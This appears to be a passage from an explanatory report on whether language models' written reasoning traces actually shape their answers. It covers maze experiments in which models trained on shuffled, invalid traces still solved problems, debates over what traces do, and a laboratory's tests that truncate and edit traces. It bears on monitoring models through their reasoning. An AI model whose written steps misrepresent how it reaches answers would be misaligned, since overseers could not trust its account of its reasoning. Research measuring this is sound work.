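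A developer with few reasoning traces should therefore keep the rechecking steps in them, even if reflective phrases in the tuned model's output are a poor sign of better reasoning. Training on those steps may improve the reasoning that the model writes before such phrases.

### Learning from another maze's trace

Training a model on traces from other problems can sometimes work as well as training it on the matching ones. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They generated the traces with A*, a standard search algorithm that records each square it considers and its distance from the start, so a program could check every step.

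They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model trained on the right trace for each maze, one on traces shuffled among the mazes, and one on only the solutions. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's base model on 50,000 mazes, with the search written out in English. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

| Model and training | Familiar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
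|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, solutions alone | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small model, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, solutions alone | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, shuffled traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, because its traces described some other maze. It still solved 83% of familiar mazes, while the model that wrote no trace solved 10%. RL then raised the shuffled-trace model's score to 99.5%, but its traces were still never valid. A model's gain in solving problems can therefore be real even when its written steps do not describe how it solves them.

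The shuffled traces may help by giving the model more computation. Each token passes through the whole network, and later tokens can use the results even if the words are irrelevant. The earlier finding that dots don't help may not contradict this, because the chat model in that test had never trained on dots. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps.

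Training on correct traces may also have hurt the small models' performance. A model that writes out its search of the maze can make mistakes before it writes the path. Across all the tests, 36% of the traces from the model trained on correct traces contained garbled steps, compared with 10% from the model trained on shuffled ones. If such mistakes made the path wrong, the correct traces did affect the answer, often for the worse.

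The results for Qwen3-8B support a much weaker conclusion. Shuffled traces were no better than solutions alone on these three kinds of maze, so they seem to have contributed nothing. Correct traces raised the score by 21 points on mazes with long corridors but lowered it on cave-like ones. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with those for the small models. Qwen did improve greatly over its untrained score of 1.3% while writing invalid traces, but it improved as much when trained on solutions alone, so their description is hard to accept. They also suggest that Qwen may have seen mazes in pretraining and only needed to learn the format.

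The Qwen experiment is more relevant to developers who start from a pretrained model. Its result agrees with the form-only controls on mathematics, where mismatched steps usually gave much worse results than correct ones.

### What the text may be doing

Kambhampati compares a reasoning trace to mumbling that jogs the memory. In his view, the words help a model retrieve something close to the right answer from its training, and their meaning hardly matters. He does not deny that the models work, and his group claims only that a trace need not have a readable meaning.

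Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view and told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He points to results such as an OpenAI model's May 2026 proof for a famous open problem in geometry. Such a proof shows that the model can solve very hard problems, but not which written steps it depended on. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the trace.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) offers more direct evidence that some steps affect the answer. It describes training a model to forget the content of a single step. After forgetting certain steps, the model argued for a different answer, which suggests it had used their content to reach the first one. However, people did not find the most influential steps especially plausible as explanations.

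*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that the tokens store the state of a calculation from one step to the next, and that this state need not match what the words mean in English. That fits most of the evidence. GPT-4 could not multiply without correct steps, so there the text carried the numbers it needed. The small maze models apparently used their tokens in a way no reader could follow.

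It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that findings from small open models may not hold for the newest ones. The companies that make these models hide the raw traces, so outsiders can't test this by cutting or editing them.

### The laboratory cuts its traces short

The chemistry laboratory can run these tests because it has both models' traces. It cuts each trace after the first quarter and makes the model answer immediately. The tuned model gives the same answer as with its full trace on 88% of the 400 questions, and the base model does so on 61%. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 27-point gap is not due to chance.

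Trace length could explain this result even if the tuned model uses the steps it writes. Its traces are about ten times as long, and a quarter of a 4,000-token trace has room for a whole solution, while a quarter of a 400-token trace may only restate the question. The laboratory therefore checks whether each trace already contained an answer before the cut.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
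| Answer already stated | 78 of 80 unchanged | 308 of 316 unchanged |
| No answer stated yet | 166 of 320 unchanged (52%) | 44 of 84 unchanged (52%) |
| All questions | 244 of 400 unchanged (61%) | 352 of 400 unchanged (88%) |

Where no answer had appeared yet, the two models kept their answers equally often. The 27-point gap arises because the tuned model had usually finished its solution by the cut. The 84 remaining questions are probably harder than average, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the tuned model ignores its written steps.

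To test directly whether the written steps affect the answer, the laboratory picks 200 questions with a calculation early in the trace. It changes one number in that calculation and makes the model answer immediately, as with the 14 brown-eyed students. The tuned model gives the answer that follows from the wrong number on 138 questions, and the base model does so on 134. Both models therefore use their early steps to about the same extent.

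The later steps, however, rarely changed the answer. In the 316 traces that had already stated an answer, the tuned model spent at least three quarters of its tokens on what followed. Eight of those answers changed, five from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The net gain from this rechecking was two questions out of 400, or half a percentage point.
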